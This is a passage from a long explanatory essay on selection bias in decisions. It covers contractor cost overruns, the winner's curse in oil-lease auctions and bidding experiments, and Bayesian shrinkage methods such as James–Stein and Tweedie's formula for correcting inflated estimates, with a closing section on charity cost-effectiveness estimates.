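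The model also assumes that errors in different bids for a job are independent, but all the bidders price the same list of materials, with quantities estimated by Caltrans engineers. If the engineers underestimate the amount of asphalt needed, every bid is too low, and choosing another contractor would not have helped. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge that such correlations reduce selection bias and that they cannot detect them in their data. By the formulas in the previous section, if half of the error variance were common to all the bidders, the part of the overrun due to selection would fall by about half, to a third of the total.

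The algorithm also fits each job's average cost partly to that job's final cost. If a job overran because Caltrans changed the plans, the fitted average rises for all its bidders, which can make some of the overrun look like selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also report a calculation that avoids this problem by replacing the fitted averages with the engineers' cost estimates, made before the work began. It leaves $0.63 billion of the overrun instead of $0.25 billion, which by the same subtraction puts selection at about 53%. This is better evidence, but any upward adjustment to the bids would have removed some of the overrun, whatever its cause.

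In the model, both the bids and their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite statistical tests in support, but the p-values they report (about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for the bids and 0.0005 for the 131 errors on single-bid jobs) would ordinarily count against a normal distribution. With tens of thousands of bids, even a trivial departure from normality gives a tiny p-value. The result for the errors matters more, because those errors determine the rest of the split.

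Selection probably caused a large part of the Caltrans overrun, but the data allow only a rough estimate of its share. The result also does not apply to the megaprojects that Flyvbjerg studied, because it concerns the choice of a contractor after Caltrans had decided to build, while his argument is about the forecasts that persuade governments to build.

### Which forecast to compare with the outcome

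*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) shows when the shortfall arises, though it does not estimate a split like this one. The study followed cost estimates for 292 projects in Sweden's national plans. A project's estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average between its first inclusion in a plan and the point where it was ready for construction. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4% above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%.

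The government formally decides at the go-ahead, but it rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so it effectively chooses projects using the early estimate. Anyone who compares outcomes with the later estimate will find hardly any bias, and may wrongly conclude that there was neither optimism nor selection.

The early cost increases were also very uneven, at 20% or less for half of the projects and enormous for a minority. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost instead of its average cost, which is higher because a few projects go badly wrong. That would bias the estimates systematically without optimism or deceit. Scope changes add to the problem, because if a road gains an extra junction during planning, the first estimate was for a different project.

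Eliasson concludes that nobody knows whether optimism contributes much to overruns, and he thinks the question fairly unimportant because the remedy is the same either way: planners should investigate more projects than they can build and cancel those that turn out badly. That is reasonable advice for designing a planning process, but the cause matters a great deal when judging forecasters. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö warn that financial or professional penalties for biased forecasts will be ineffective or demoralizing if most of the shortfall comes from selection. Adding a standard percentage to every estimate can make the total budget more accurate under either explanation, but it leaves the ranking of similar projects unchanged. Demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio raises the average value of the approved projects, but Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that it also widens the gap between forecast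 and outcome.

### How the error builds up in a decision tree

A decision tree lays out a series of choices and chance events, and planners use it to calculate what a strategy is worth. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) gives the example of two methods of teaching mathematics. After a trial, each school district will adopt whichever method works better there, and planners want to predict the national average test score. The obvious estimate is the average, across all districts, of the higher of each district's two trial results.

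Suppose the methods are equally good everywhere, and each trial result has an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The higher result is then too high by an average of about 2.3 points (0.56 × 4). Averaging over 100 districts reduces the random error in the national figure to about 0.3 points, but the overestimate stays at 2.3 because the bias is upward in every district. The prediction looks precise but is wrong by about seven times its apparent margin of error. A company that budgets for 100 separate choices by adding up the winning estimates also adds up their overestimates.

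If one method is truly better by d points, the expected disappointment in that district is

s × φ(d/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between the two results (here 4√2, or 5.7 points) and φ is the height of the bell curve. It falls from 2.3 points at no difference to 1.4 at a difference of 5.7 points and 0.3 at 11.3.

The local choices can still be sound, as Gelman stresses, but the overestimate can distort a choice earlier in the decision tree. Suppose one strategy commits to a single design now, while another keeps four designs open and picks the best after a test. If all the designs are equally good, the second strategy will appear better by an average of 1.03 standard deviations of the estimation error. Keeping options open is valuable when the designs differ, but a tree built from raw estimates exaggerates that value. Rogard and colleagues propose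 two corrections, one based on resampling and one on a Bayesian model.

### What records to keep

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö note that few companies keep careful records of estimated values. To find out later why its projects disappointed, an organization should record:

- **The estimate for every option, above all the rejected ones.** This includes ideas that someone dropped at an early screening, and each estimate should stand as it did on the day of the choice.
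- **The date when each choice became hard to reverse**, which may be years before the formal approval.
- **The reason for each choice.** If a manager overruled the ranking because of something that is not in the file, the method above can go wrong.
- **The inputs that several estimates share**, such as a price forecast or a list of quantities.
- **Second estimates for a sample of options**, made independently of the first, to show how large the errors are.
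- **Final costs and benefits, measured in the same way as the forecasts.** The cost of each change in scope needs its own figure, which Eliasson found that project reports rarely give.
- **Decisions with only one candidate**, and projects that went ahead regardless of their estimates. A consistent shortfall among these points to systematic bias.
- **The outcomes of rejected options, where they are visible.** An investor can look up what happened to the shares it did not buy.

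## How to bid when winning means having guessed highest

A bidder in an auction has to lower its expectations before bidding, because the winning bid is also the price, whereas an organization that picks a project can lower them after the choice.

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much, and each bidder has only a private estimate. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) contrasts this with a private-value auction, where bidders know what the item is worth to them and are uncertain only about their rivals. Most real auctions mix the two. For example, the buyer of a painting may want to hang it on the wall and also hope to resell it.

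### How an oil company found the effect

In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid on at a sale of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, one of the three engineers who later described the winner's curse, recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that his colleague Bill Campbell decided to bid about 30% less than the estimated value at the next sale. Meanwhile, the geologists had lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, and the geophysicists had lowered their estimates of the targets' size. None of them knew about the others' cuts, which together made the bids so low that the company bought nothing.

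Campbell and Bob Clapp then simulated the bidding on a computer with 20,000 random trials. The resulting rule was to bid about 30% of one's own estimate, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. According to Capen, the company used the method from 1967 until its merger with BP more than 30 years later.

A cut of 70% can be reasonable because estimates of the oil under an unexplored tract are often wrong by a large factor. Suppose ten companies bid, and an error of one standard deviation means a factor of two. The expected maximum of ten normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is typically about 2.9 times the true value (2 to the power 1.54). A company that won by bidding a third of its estimate would do little better than break even.

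Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) also drew attention to the number of rivals. In a passage that Thaler quotes in *Anomalies* (1988), they say a company that beats two or three others may feel fine about its luck, but one that beats 50 should feel "ill".

Their evidence for the curse was that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases year after year. They also had a stake in the claim, because the whole industry would gain at the government's expense if every company lowered its bids. Capen remembers that a vice president at Atlantic called publication "legalized collusion". Kagel also mentions possible collusion as a reason many economists doubted the claim.

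### How much to subtract from the estimate

In the standard model, the true value is v, and each of n bidders receives an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between v − ε and v + ε. The n estimates divide this range, which is 2ε wide, into n + 1 gaps that are equally long on average. The highest estimate lies one gap below the top, so on average it exceeds the true value by

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

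If ε is $12 million, the highest estimate is too high by an average of $7.2 million with 4 bidders and $9 million with 7.

If everyone bids in the same way, the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Bidders do not know in advance whether their estimate is the highest, but their bid matters only if it is, so they should value the item as if they had already won. With 4 bidders and no other information about the value, that means subtracting $7.2 million from the estimate.

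If everyone bid that amount, the winner would only break even on average. A bidder who went slightly lower would win a little less often but would profit on the remaining wins, so a rational bid has to be lower still.

To find out how much lower, suppose that all bidders subtract the same amount d, and one of them considers raising her bid by a small amount δ. She would pay δ more in the auctions she was going to win anyway, which are one in n. She would also win some extra auctions, those in which the best rival's estimate beat hers by less than δ. These occur with a probability of δ/2ε, and in such near-ties her own estimate is too high by an average of ε(n − 2)/n, so each extra win earns her d − ε(n − 2)/n. In equilibrium, the cost and the gain balance:

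δ/n = (δ/2ε) × [d − ε(n − 2)/n].

The solution is d = ε, whatever the number of bidders.

| Bidders | Correction for having the highest estimate ($ million) | Further cut, equal to the winner's average profit ($ million) | Total cut ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 12 |

With more rivals, the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value, so bidders need to lower their bids more to correct for it. But someone else is also more likely to win with a slightly higher bid, so bidders have less room to lower their bids for profit. When errors are evenly spread, these two effects cancel exactly, and the number of rivals doesn't change how much to bid for a given estimate.

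With normal errors they do not cancel. The same reasoning gives a total cut, in standard deviations of the error, of

m(n) + s²(n)/m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum, as before, and s²(n) is the variance of the maximum. The first term is the correction and the second is the profit margin. The total is 1.77 with two bidders, 1.51 with three or four, 1.64 with seven and 2.02 with twenty. A third bidder therefore makes the others bid higher, but beyond four the need for caution dominates and each further rival should make them bid lower.

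### What changes when rivals are choosing too

A single decision maker who ranks projects sees all the scores, but a bidder sees only their own estimate. A bidder who wins learns that every rival who followed the same rule had a lower estimate, which suggests that the winning estimate was too high. Bidders can predict this before the auction and lower their bids to allow for it.

Robert Wilson modeled such auctions in the 1960s and 1970s, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber generalized the theory in 1982. In equilibrium the winner still overestimates the item by just as much as before, but nobody loses money on average. Thaler, who uses "winner's curse" to mean an actual loss, says it cannot occur if all bidders are rational. As Kagel points out, many theorists use the term for the overestimate itself, even when bidders have fully allowed for it, and this double meaning explains some of the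 disagreement over whether oil companies were "cursed".

In the model with evenly spread errors, subtracting $12 million still earns more than any other fixed cut if three rivals each bid their full estimates. It also never loses money, because no estimate is more than $12 million too high. But the careful bidder then wins only one auction in 64 instead of one in four, and earns an average of $2.4 million per win instead of $4.8 million.

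### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment to demonstrate the curse. They auctioned four objects to each of 12 classes of MBA students at Boston University, 419 students in all. Some were jars of coins, such as 800 pennies, and others were paper clips with a stated value, such as 200 large ones at 4 cents each. Every object was worth $8, but the students did not know this. The winner received the object's value in money.

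The researchers told each class how many people were bidding against each other, from 4 to 26. They averaged the highest bid over every possible group of that size in the class, rather than dividing the class into actual groups.

The students' estimates averaged $5.13, well below the true value, which should have protected them. But the winning bid averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The winner lost money in 26 of the 48 auctions. Most students bid much less than their own estimates, but they did not bid less when there were more rivals, and they lowered their bids by only 3 cents for each extra dollar in the range they considered plausible.

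A few grossly inflated bids strongly affected these averages, as Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge. Bold bidding as well as high estimates helped people win, so the $2 loss does not show how badly a typical bidder misjudged what winning implied. The students also could not learn from one auction to the next, because they got no results until the end.

### What bidders learn from experience

John Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues dealt with both problems in a long series of experiments. They used the model above, with a true value drawn at random in each round, and told the bidders how large ε was. Each bidder started with some cash and had to leave if it ran out. After each round, the bidders saw all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit or loss.

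In the first nine auctions of 11 sessions with novice bidders, the winner lost an average of $2.57, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17% of the auctions, and 41% of the participants went bankrupt. Overbidding was too common to be explained by a few reckless people, since 59% of all bids were higher than the item's expected value to someone with the highest estimate. Kagel reports that professional bidders from the construction industry also suffered the winner's curse in a version where the lowest bid won.

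The results for more experienced bidders depend on the number of rivals. The errors differ in size from row to row of the table, so each profit should be compared with the equilibrium profit beside it.

| Experience | Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ε = $12) | 4 | −$1.32 | $5.01 |
| None (ε = $12) | 7 | −$3.75 | $2.76 |
| At least one earlier session | 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
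| At least one earlier session | 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| "Super-experienced" (ε = $18) | 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| "Super-experienced" (ε = $18) | 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The first two rows match the worked example, with dollars in place of millions. If the highest estimate always won, novices in groups of four subtracted about $5.90 from their estimates, and those in groups of seven about $5.30. The equilibrium cut is $12 in both cases. The novices made roughly half that cut and did not cut more when they faced more rivals. Kagel considers such partial adjustment a promising explanation of the results as a whole.

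Bidders with some experience had learned to make money against two or three rivals, but they lost money in larger groups, where they bid more aggressively instead of less. Kagel concludes that they had learned what worked in one setting without understanding why. *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) describes them as sensitive to the strategic side of the auction but not to the problem of valuing the item.

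A second test announced the lowest estimate to all bidders. In equilibrium this should raise the seller's revenue, because bidders with less to fear from what others know can bid closer to the value. It did so in small groups. In groups of six or seven, revenue fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78. The most optimistic bidders evidently learned from the announcement that their estimates were too high, as one would expect if they had not already allowed for this.

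An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, reveals similar information as rivals drop out. With seven novices and ε = $12, the average loss fell from $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions to $1.80. But warning novices that one rival knew the exact value did not make them bid significantly less.

### Objections to the laboratory results

Robert Hansen and John Lott argued in 1991 that the overbidding might be rational. Participants could not lose more than their cash balance, so someone nearly bankrupt could gamble with the experimenters' money. Kagel and Levin replied with simulations for ε = $30, in which a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders never had less than that. If limited losses were the cause, overbidding should also have been worst when there were few rivals, but it was worst when there were many.

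Lind and Plott changed the design by giving participants a second, reliable source of income to cover their losses, and largely confirmed the original results. Cox, Dinkin and Smith refilled everyone's balance in every round, so that nobody could go bankrupt, and found no less overbidding, and in some comparisons more. Kagel notes that they paid out the earnings from only a few of those rounds, so participants may not have taken them seriously. Even so, limited losses are a poor explanation of the curse as a whole.

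Selection among the bidders is a better reason for doubt, though it affects the claims about learning more than those about the curse. Bankrupt participants had to leave, and others who had lost money may have been less willing to come back. The experienced groups may therefore have done better partly because the worst bidders had gone. Selection cannot explain why novices lost money in their first nine auctions, or why group size mattered. Three of Kagel and Levin's groups bid in both small and large auctions, and all three had lower profits in the large ones. In one group, profits fell from $7.53 to −$2.92.

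*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) experimentally compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders are uncertain about a probability instead of a value. Bidders overbid substantially in the ordinary auctions, but their bids in the probability auctions were consistent with equilibrium. The paper attributes the difference to how people estimate what the item is worth, not to how they turn that estimate into a bid, which agrees with Kagel and Levin's 1986 conclusion. The result also suggests that the size of the curse depends on how a problem is presented, so a loss measured with jars of coins or random numbers may be a poor guide to losses elsewhere.

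### Did the oil companies overpay?

The field evidence is harder to interpret. Kagel cites a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau which found that winners of early offshore leases lost money on average when seven or more companies had bid. Those losses are consistent with the winner's curse, but most tracts attracted fewer than six bids. Companies may have corrected properly for the number of rivals they expected, then bid too high on the few tracts that attracted more. Hendricks and his colleagues preferred this explanation.

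Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) ran a more direct test in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, comparing bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, in areas where nobody had yet drilled. For each tract, they added up the oil and gas produced through 1991, valued it at prices on the date of the auction, and subtracted drilling costs and royalties. In 1982 dollars, the average tract was worth $10.5 million and the average winning bid was $6.2 million.

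They measured the bad news in winning by comparing the average value of all tracts on which a large company bid a given amount with the average value of the tracts it won with that bid. The tracts won were worth $2.7 million less where at most six large companies were potential bidders, and $6.1 million less where there were more than six. The second figure is three quarters of the average winning bid on those tracts, so a company that ignored the effect could easily have lost money.

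On the whole, the 12 largest bidders took the winner's curse into account. Most of them bid about a third of what a tract was worth on average when they won it. Profits per tract were about the same whether competition was strong or weak. The data were also inconsistent with a model in which companies consider only their own estimates and overlook what winning implies. Texaco was an exception, because the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids.

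The bids fit equilibrium theory well but not completely. On the more competitive tracts, the theory held for bids between about $500,000 and $10 million. On the less competitive tracts, companies tended to overestimate the value when they bid high. This is the opposite of the laboratory pattern, in which the problem arose in larger groups.

These results depend on how one calculates the profits. High oil prices after 1973 may have led companies to produce more than they had expected when they bid, which would make their bids look more cautious than they were. The calculation also discounts future income at only 5% a year and leaves out the cost of surveys, which Hendricks and colleagues put at several hundred thousand dollars per bidder per tract. The tests of bidding behavior cover only the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often, so they provide little evidence about the hundreds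 of occasional bidders, who are more likely to resemble the novices in the laboratory.

Some economists have questioned whether the common-value model fits oil leases. Li, Perrigne and Vuong assume that companies have different private values, for instance because their drilling costs differ. A high bid may then reflect low costs instead of optimism. Hendricks and colleagues reply that private values would imply profits of around $20 million per tract, which is implausible when a survey costs so little. Costs also vary too little to explain why the second-highest bid averaged only 56% of the highest. They have no formal test, but their argument is convincing for tracts where nobody yet knows whether there is any oil.

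### Making the correction inside a company

A bidder needs to allow for more rivals than those who bid, because on a typical tract several companies paid for a survey of the area and then decided not to bid. Hendricks and colleagues point out that, for a given number of potential bidders, having few active ones is further bad news for the winner, because the others were probably discouraged by what they saw.

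Someone also has to be responsible for the correction. At Atlantic, several departments each made it, and the company won nothing. Kagel describes the opposite failure at another oil company, where the bidding department began to cut its bids relative to the geologists' estimates. The company then won few tracts, and the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates to compensate.

Experience corrects such mistakes slowly. Capen says managers disliked low bids because they wanted to win leases, and that the results often took five to ten years to appear, by which time the people responsible had moved on. Laboratory participants learned the true value after every round, but even the most experienced still bid too high.

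## How to correct scores with prior information: shrinkage

Someone who ranks projects can see every score and correct each one before choosing, whereas a bidder has to infer what rivals know. Smith and Winkler propose correcting the scores with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, and describe the result as "disciplined skepticism". Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each score toward the value one expected before seeing the score.

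### The procedure

1. State a prior, meaning the average true value one expects from options like these and how widely their true values vary.
2. State how large the error in each score is likely to be.
3. Combine the two to get each option's posterior mean, which is its average true value given the scores.
4. Rank the options by posterior mean, and budget on the winner's posterior mean instead of its score.

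If everything is normal and the errors are independent, step 3 is the regression formula from earlier, with a separate reliability for each option.

Suppose true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Option A scores 10, but its error has a standard deviation of 5. Option B scores 7, and its error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Option | Score | Error | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
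| A | 10 | 5 | 4/29 = 0.14 | 5.7 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6.6 |

The correction puts B ahead, with about a 67% chance of being better than A. A would have needed a score of 16.6 to tie.

If all the errors are equally large and the same prior applies to every option, shrinkage changes the forecast for each option but not their ranking. If the priors differ, the ranking can change even when the errors are equally large. For example, if two projects have the same score but one is of a kind that usually fails, that project's corrected score will be lower.

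A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows how much the order can matter. It has 30 charitable programs whose true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. The estimates have an error standard deviation of 50 for 15 of the programs and 200 for the other 15. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose one of the noisier programs 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring those programs saved nearly twice as many lives.

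Shrinkage did better still. It multiplies the accurate estimates by 0.8 and the noisy ones by 0.2, so a noisy program needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. The donor then chose an accurately measured program 90% of the time, and chose the right kind of program 75% of the time instead of about 30%. As titotal points out, the right weight depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true values. If one group of programs has errors twice as large but its true effects also vary twice as much, its estimates deserve the same weight as the other group's.

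### Why the disappointment disappears

Let V(i) be the true value of option i, and let v̂(i) be its posterior mean given all the scores. The chooser picks w, the option with the highest posterior mean. The scores determine w, so for any particular set of scores, the average true value of w is v̂(w) by the definition of a posterior mean. The average of v̂(w) − V(w) is therefore zero for every set of scores, and so it is zero overall. No other choice based on the same scores has a higher average true value.

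If the prior is correct, the correction to a given score does not depend on the number of options. An estimate of $75 million needs the same correction whether it was the highest of 3 or of 3,000. A longer list tends to produce a higher top score, but the formula already subtracts more from higher scores.

Posterior means are biased in the earlier sense, though. With the prior above and B's accuracy, an option truly worth 10 gets an average score of 10 but an average posterior mean of 9. The correction therefore undervalues excellent projects on average, but the chooser can't tell an excellent project from an ordinary one with a lucky score, and there are more ordinary ones. The correction doesn't eliminate regret either, because noise still sometimes puts a worse option ahead of the best one.

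### Learning the prior from the scores

The prior is often unknown. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the same batch of scores that they then correct. The simplest method estimates the prior's variance by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, as in the earlier example of two teams valuing 100 projects.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small test case with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box is labeled 50, with practically no error. For the other nine, the reader used 20-sided dice, and the labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes held 45 coins, including the one marked 60, which looks like the obvious choice. Other readers protested that 60 was still the right choice for anyone who didn't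 know how the coins were distributed.

The labels give some indication of how much the boxes' contents vary. The labels have a variance of 71.5, and the difference between two 20-sided dice has a variance of 66.5, so the dice would explain nearly all the variation. Subtracting leaves a variance of 5 for the contents, and dividing that by 71.5 gives a reliability of 0.07. The expected number of coins in the box marked 60 is then 49.4, slightly fewer than in the safe box.

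A better-known method, the James–Stein estimator, gives a different answer. For k scores with the same error variance σ², it is

corrected score = Ū + [1 − (k − 3)σ²/S] × (U − Ū),

where Ū is the average score and S is the sum of the squared deviations from it. The square bracket is an estimate of the reliability. It contains k − 3 instead of the usual k − 1 because dividing by a noisy estimate of the variance would otherwise exaggerate the error's share. For the nine boxes the bracket is 0.30, which leaves the box marked 60 with 52.0 coins and still ahead of the safe one. Nine labels are too few to determine the prior, and here the choice depends on it. Even so, the James–Stein correction reduces the total squared error of the nine labels from 686 to 166.

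If the errors are independent and normal and there are at least four options, the James–Stein estimator has a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the estimator famous in the 1970s by using it to predict baseball players' later batting averages from their early-season ones. But the guarantee covers the total error over all options, and someone who has picked a winner cares mainly about one. *The projack*, a paper on large genomic studies, makes a similar point about researchers who care mostly about their strongest results. If one option really is exceptional, the estimator pulls its estimate toward those of the mediocre options, which can make it less accurate.

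Both methods summarize the prior by a mean and a spread. Tweedie's formula makes no assumption about the prior's shape:

E[V | U] = U + σ² × (slope of log f at U).

Here U is an option's score, V is its true value, and σ² is the variance of the errors. The errors must be normal, with the same variance for every option. The function f is the density of the scores, or the height of their smoothed histogram. The slope of the logarithm of f at U is the proportional rate at which the histogram rises or falls there.

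The formula follows from differentiating f. The density f(u) sums, over every possible true value v, the share of options with that value times the height of the error curve at u − v. For a normal error curve, differentiating with respect to u multiplies each term by (v − u)/σ², so the slope of f is f(u) × (E[V | u] − u)/σ². Dividing by f(u) gives the slope of log f, which is (E[V | u] − u)/σ². Solving for E[V | u] gives Tweedie's formula.

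Suppose a company has estimates for 1,000 projects, with an error standard deviation of $10 million. It finds 21 estimates between $69 million and $71 million, and 6 between $79 million and $81 million. From $70 million to $80 million, the logarithm of the density of estimates therefore falls by about ln(21/6), or 1.25, which is 0.125 per million dollars. Multiplying this slope by the error variance, 10² = 100, gives a correction of $12.5 million, so a project with an estimate of $75 million is worth about $62.5 million on average. The correction is downward because there are more projects just below $75 million than just above it, which makes an estimate of $75 million more likely to be too high than too low.

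*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* calls it amazing that Tweedie's formula works "in complete absence of knowledge of the prior distribution". The formula still needs the error variance and a good estimate of the slope of the log density of scores. That slope is hardest to estimate at the top score, because few scores lie just below it and none lie above. An analyst has to extend a smooth curve into that region, and the curve's shape determines the size of the deduction. If the density falls like a normal curve, the deduction grows with the score. If it falls exponentially, the deduction is the same for every high score, and if it falls more slowly, like a power law, the deduction is smallest for the highest scores.

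Another option is a hierarchical model, which allows for uncertainty about the prior's mean and spread by treating them as further unknowns. Gelman notes that his 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both use this approach.

### Whether selection needs a further correction

Classical statistics judges a method by how it performs over repeated samples, with the true values held fixed. By that standard, anyone who reports the best of many results has to correct for having selected it. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to a puzzling contrast with Bayesian statistics, where a posterior mean already takes all the data into account and so, in his words, "no further adjustment for selection is required".

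Stephen Senn replied in 2008 with an example about drug compounds, which *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts. The compounds' true effects are independent and have a variance of 1, and the errors in their scores have a variance of 4. The posterior mean of the best compound is then one fifth of its score, regardless of how many others the researchers tested. But if the compounds belong to one class and so tend to be good or bad together, the posterior mean also depends on the other compounds' results.

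Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derive exact formulas for this case. Suppose there are ten compounds, half of the variance in true effects is common to the class, and the best one scores 3.25. Its expected effect is then 0.51 if the other nine scores average 0, but only 0.09 if they average −1. Someone who knows all ten scores needs no further correction, because the scores already show which one is highest. Someone who knows only the winning score has to allow for its being the best of ten, which lowers the estimate to 0.40 from the 0.65 expected for a compound picked in advance.

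Dawid is therefore right about a chooser who uses all the scores. But readers of a report that mentions only the winner don't have all the evidence, so they have to allow for the selection. Lu and Deng show that this correction raises the estimate of the winner's true value if the errors have more in common than the true values do. In that case, the fact that every rival scored lower suggests that the shared error was unfavorable.

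*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes another case where selection matters, from tests of product changes at Meta. A correct prior is enough when a company tests many different changes and launches those with good results, but a company that tests one change many times and counts only the runs that went well also has to correct for selection. Suppose a change with no effect goes through 20 tests whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best result will be 1.87 on average. An analyst who treats it as a single test, with a prior that also has a standard deviation of 1, will estimate an effect of 0.93. The prior doesn't correct for picking the best of the 20 results, because it describes how effects vary between changes and all 20 tests were of the same change. An analyst who used all 20 results would get an estimate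 close to zero.

Bayes' rule also does not help if the prior is almost flat, that is, if it treats a huge true value as about as likely as a modest one. The posterior mean is then nearly the same as the raw score, so on average the winner's true value falls short of its estimate by about as much as before. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports Dawid's view that a Bayesian answer is unreasonable if it resembles an unreasonable classical one, but that Bayes' rule itself is not at fault.

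### What a wrong prior costs

In the earlier example of 100 options, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the winner has an average score of 3.55 but an average true value of 1.77. The chooser's forecast of the winner's true value depends on how widely the chooser believes true values vary.

| Assumed spread of true values | Assumed reliability | Forecast for the winner | Disappointment |
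|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Someone who thinks the options vary twice as much as they do still has 60% of the original disappointment. The same option wins in every row because all the scores are equally noisy. With unequal noise, a wrong prior can also change the choice. Option B beat option A above because the standard deviation of true values was 2, but A would win if that standard deviation were more than 3.9.

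A large batch of scores can show that a prior is wrong. True values with a standard deviation of 2 would produce scores with a standard deviation of 2.24, but the scores in this example have a standard deviation of only 1.41. With 100 options, chance could hardly explain such a gap. With only four or five, this check is unlikely to detect a bad prior. Mudd and colleagues recommend a general version of the check, which is to simulate data from the model and compare them with the real data.

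They also propose a correction that depends less on getting the prior right. It adjusts the prior's spread separately for each experiment, so a result far from the rest can be shrunk less. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was correct, but the new method did better when the prior had the wrong mean or when large effects were more common than it assumed. The new method also did better than the raw results in every setting they tried.

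Their test on real data used 167 experiments that had each been run twice. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with the raw results, and the new method reduced it by 21%. This is useful evidence because a repeat of an experiment is independent of the luck in the first run. It is weaker evidence about severe selection, though, because the 90% intervals around the raw results had 92% coverage. Coverage that close to the intended 90% would be surprising if these had been mostly lucky winners.

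### The dispute over charity estimates

Charity evaluators compare very different programs, often with little evidence, and have argued for years about whether shrinkage works for them. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to the charity with the highest result. He compared them to someone who prefers a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

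BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to every beer's real reviews. By that formula, the first restaurant would get 3.97 and the second 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews are a prior, and Karnofsky could find no formal reason for choosing ten instead of one or a hundred. He believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically.

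Karnofsky proposed a normal prior for charities, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 5 if its error standard deviation is 1, and to 0.1 if its error standard deviation is 10. If the error standard deviation always equals the estimate X, the posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. Karnofsky used this result to answer "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an unimaginably large harm. His answer depends on the assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error standard deviation were fixed at 1, the posterior mean would be X/2 and would rise without limit as X grew.

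Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations to effective charities, agreed with adjusting estimates and replied that his group already did so informally. But he thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like Pascal's Mugging, and only a useful approximation for health programs, some of which do harm and some of which save more money than they cost. Karnofsky answered that Giving What We Can still published raw estimates and seemed to rank charities by them. Ord said that the group had no other computed figures, and that people tend to dislike figures with a large subjective component.

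Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, his guess at GiveWell's view, a typical charity of this kind needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ only by a factor of 10, his guess at Giving What We Can's view, it needs about $260. Two groups that agree on the method and the estimate could therefore still differ by a factor of 17 in the cost per life they expect before examining a particular charity.

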